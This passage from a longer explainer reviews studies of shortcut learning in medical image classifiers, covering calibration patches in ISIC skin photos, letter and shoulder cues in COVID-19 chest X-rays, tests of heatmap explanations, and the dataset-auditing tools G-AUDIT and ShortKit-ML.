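The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues retrieved 19,298 pictures of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from it. A coloured, elliptical patch appears in 8,973 of the benign pictures (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. The patches look like sticking plasters, but Nauta and colleagues describe them as colour calibration charts.

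### Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion

Nauta and colleagues trained the last layers of a VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. For the insertion test, they cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them into malignant test pictures. They excluded pictures where the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

They also ran the reverse test, using an inpainting program to replace the patches in benign pictures with artificial skin. Finally, they removed the patches from the training pictures in the same way and trained a second classifier on the edited pictures.

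| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions recognised, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant lesions recognised, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Malignant pictures whose label changed | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Benign lesions recognised, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign lesions recognised, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |

The original classifier's flip rate was 69.5%, meaning that the patch changed its answer to "benign" in about 251 of the 361 pictures, even though the lesion was still fully visible. The paper describes this rate as a share of the lesions that the classifier had first recognised, but the first two rows show that it is a share of all 361. As a share of the lesions first recognised, the rate is about 78%.

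Removing a patch changed only 21.1% of the benign labels. The calculation used for the marked dogs predicts this difference, because a missing patch lowers the log-odds of "benign" by only 0.63.

As a control, Nauta and colleagues filled the area under each pasted patch with artificial skin. The probabilities changed little, so the patch's effect doesn't come from hiding the skin underneath. But this control doesn't measure the effect of adding a bright object. The retrained classifier gives a rough estimate of that effect. It was trained without whole patches, yet pasting one in still changed a third of its labels. If any unfamiliar coloured object would do the same, the learned link accounts for only about 36 of the 69.5 points.

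That estimate may be too low. The outlines used to remove the patches did not always cover them completely. The researchers enlarged the outlines, but the second classifier could have learned the same link from any coloured rim that remained. This might explain why a pasted patch lowered that classifier's probability of "malignant" in 93.4% of the pictures. The researchers suggest that the patch was unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar object could just as well have raised the probability.

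Nauta and colleagues don't break down the flips by patch size or position. They report only that the results were similar when they included pictures where the patch covered part of the lesion.

An ordinary test would have hidden much of the problem. The classifier recognised 75.0% of all benign lesions, but this figure combines 99.9% of those with a patch and 53.7% of those without. The patches can't explain the whole gap, because the classifier still recognised 78.8% of the patched lesions after the patches were removed. Patches seem to appear more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

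### Training against the patch

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had earlier tried to stop a VGG-16 from using the patches. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's logits into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the rest. After converting β to a scale like that of probabilities, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

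total loss = prediction loss + λ × |β(patch) − target|

The target corresponds to the patch having no importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the AUC for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones.

| Training | AUC, all test pictures | AUC, test pictures without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out training pictures with patches | 0.93 | 0.88 |
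| CDEP | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| An older method that penalises gradients | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The gain from CDEP is small. Most of the ordinary network's drop in AUC from 0.93 to 0.87 probably occurs because the pictures without patches are harder, not because the network relied on the patches. The network in the second row was trained on pictures without patches, and its AUC dropped almost as much.

The evidence that CDEP reduced reliance on the patches comes from heatmaps, which gave the patches less weight after training. This evidence is weak, as it was for the networks guided on pictures of clothes, and Rieger and colleagues did not paste patches into malignant pictures. CDEP did change the predicted labels in a simpler task, where a grey patch added to one corner of handwritten digit images indicated the class. There it raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2%.

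### Letters and shoulders on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had usually taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a convolutional network in the same way. Their positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 from a single American hospital.

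Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders.

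To test the effect of the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The second change multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size up to 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive X-ray's log-odds as much, and at most about 1 in 200 raised the negative X-ray's as much.

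This is strong evidence that the letters matter, but it comes from one pair of pictures. The researchers don't give the log-odds before the swap, so it is unclear whether either label changed. Each swap also removed one letter and added another, so the figures combine the two effects.

In a similar test, moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than almost any random patch did. For the diaphragm and the brightness of the borders, the evidence comes only from the heatmaps or the image generator.

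When DeGrave and colleagues tested the network on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, it lost half of its predictive performance, measured by AUC. A network trained on the Valencia pictures also did well on new pictures from its own sources and badly on those from the other sources. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

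A drop in accuracy at other hospitals doesn't identify the cue responsible, and a small drop would not prove that a network doesn't rely on spurious cues. Shoulder position differed between the positive and negative X-rays in both collections, so a network could rely on it and still appear accurate on both.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such differences with networks that each detect only one property, such as sharpness. If a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, its property is a possible shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections from medical professionals. These results are correlations in the data and don't cover letters or shoulders.

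Several hospitals did install at least one of the faulty networks, COVID-Net, according to Imaging Technology News, though possibly only for research.

### A tag that the user does not suspect

DeGrave and colleagues recommend checking models with heatmaps and similar tools before clinical use. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such tools help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

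They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, after pasting a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training picture from the youngest group. They then pasted the tag onto pictures that a network had assigned to other groups and measured the share that moved to the youngest, a flip rate they called the "spurious score". They classed a network as reliant on the tag if its score was above 85% and as normal if it was below 10%.

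The normal networks act as a control for the pasting, so a flip rate above 85% must come almost entirely from what the reliant networks had learned. But the researchers chose the networks by their flip rate, so the rate doesn't show how often training on tagged pictures produces such strong reliance.

They next compared heatmaps from both kinds of network using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. An ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag.

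| Comparison | Three heatmap methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged picture, against the ideal heatmap | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged picture, against the ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reliant network against normal network, picture without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

Heatmaps can reveal the tag if the user looks at a tagged picture (first row), but they also tend to highlight the tag when the network ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

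The third row represents a user who has no tagged pictures, as with the sheep and the red square. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the problem in this situation. Yet on their scale, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the two networks, so the tag had changed something. A user with only one network couldn't make this comparison, and the difference wouldn't identify a tag as the cause. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

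TCAV, which tests for a chosen concept, detected reliance on the tag with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. When people had no warning about possible cues, their median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but only people who had received a warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

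### Auditing the data before training

A tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration looks for possible shortcuts in the data instead of the network. It attracted attention in July 2026, when ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, had described it the year before under the name G-AUDIT. It gives two scores to every recorded attribute of a picture, such as the patient's age or the year:

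utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

detectability = H(attribute) − H(attribute, given a network's guess from the picture)

H is uncertainty, measured here in bits, and the tool also adjusts the scores for the number of categories. Suppose two clinics supply equally many skin photographs, and 30% of the lesions are malignant at one and 10% at the other. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.722 bits to 0.675 on average, so the clinic's utility is 0.047 before adjustment. A network can exploit this only if it can identify the clinic from the picture, perhaps from a ruler or the camera quality.

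To measure detectability, the researchers train a ResNet-18 to predict the attribute and test it on pictures held out from training. When the disease affects how the picture looks, they train separate networks for malignant and benign pictures, because a single network might predict the attribute from signs of the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 training pictures.

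| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original picture height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original picture width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The networks detected them even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions, so the networks must have used traces other than image size. The scores show only that a classifier could use these attributes. A doctor has to judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a sign of disease.

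To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily visible artificial mark to the training pictures and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the classifier on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong class. When the mark had predicted the label in training as well as the top attributes did, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit on the harm from those attributes, because a network can't detect them as easily as the mark and they won't always mislead it.

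Coloured patches are missing from the table because the audit covered only attributes recorded with the pictures. G-AUDIT can examine attributes that nobody suspects, but only if someone has recorded them. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), did identify nearly invisible planted marks in tests with hundreds of trained models.

*ShortKit-ML* combines many detectors to check a network's features for shortcuts. On artificial data without a shortcut, three of twelve detectors raised false alarms, but there was no case in which seven or more flagged a shortcut together. In a collection of chest X-rays, the features almost completely separated men from women, so sex is available as a shortcut, whether or not a classifier uses it.
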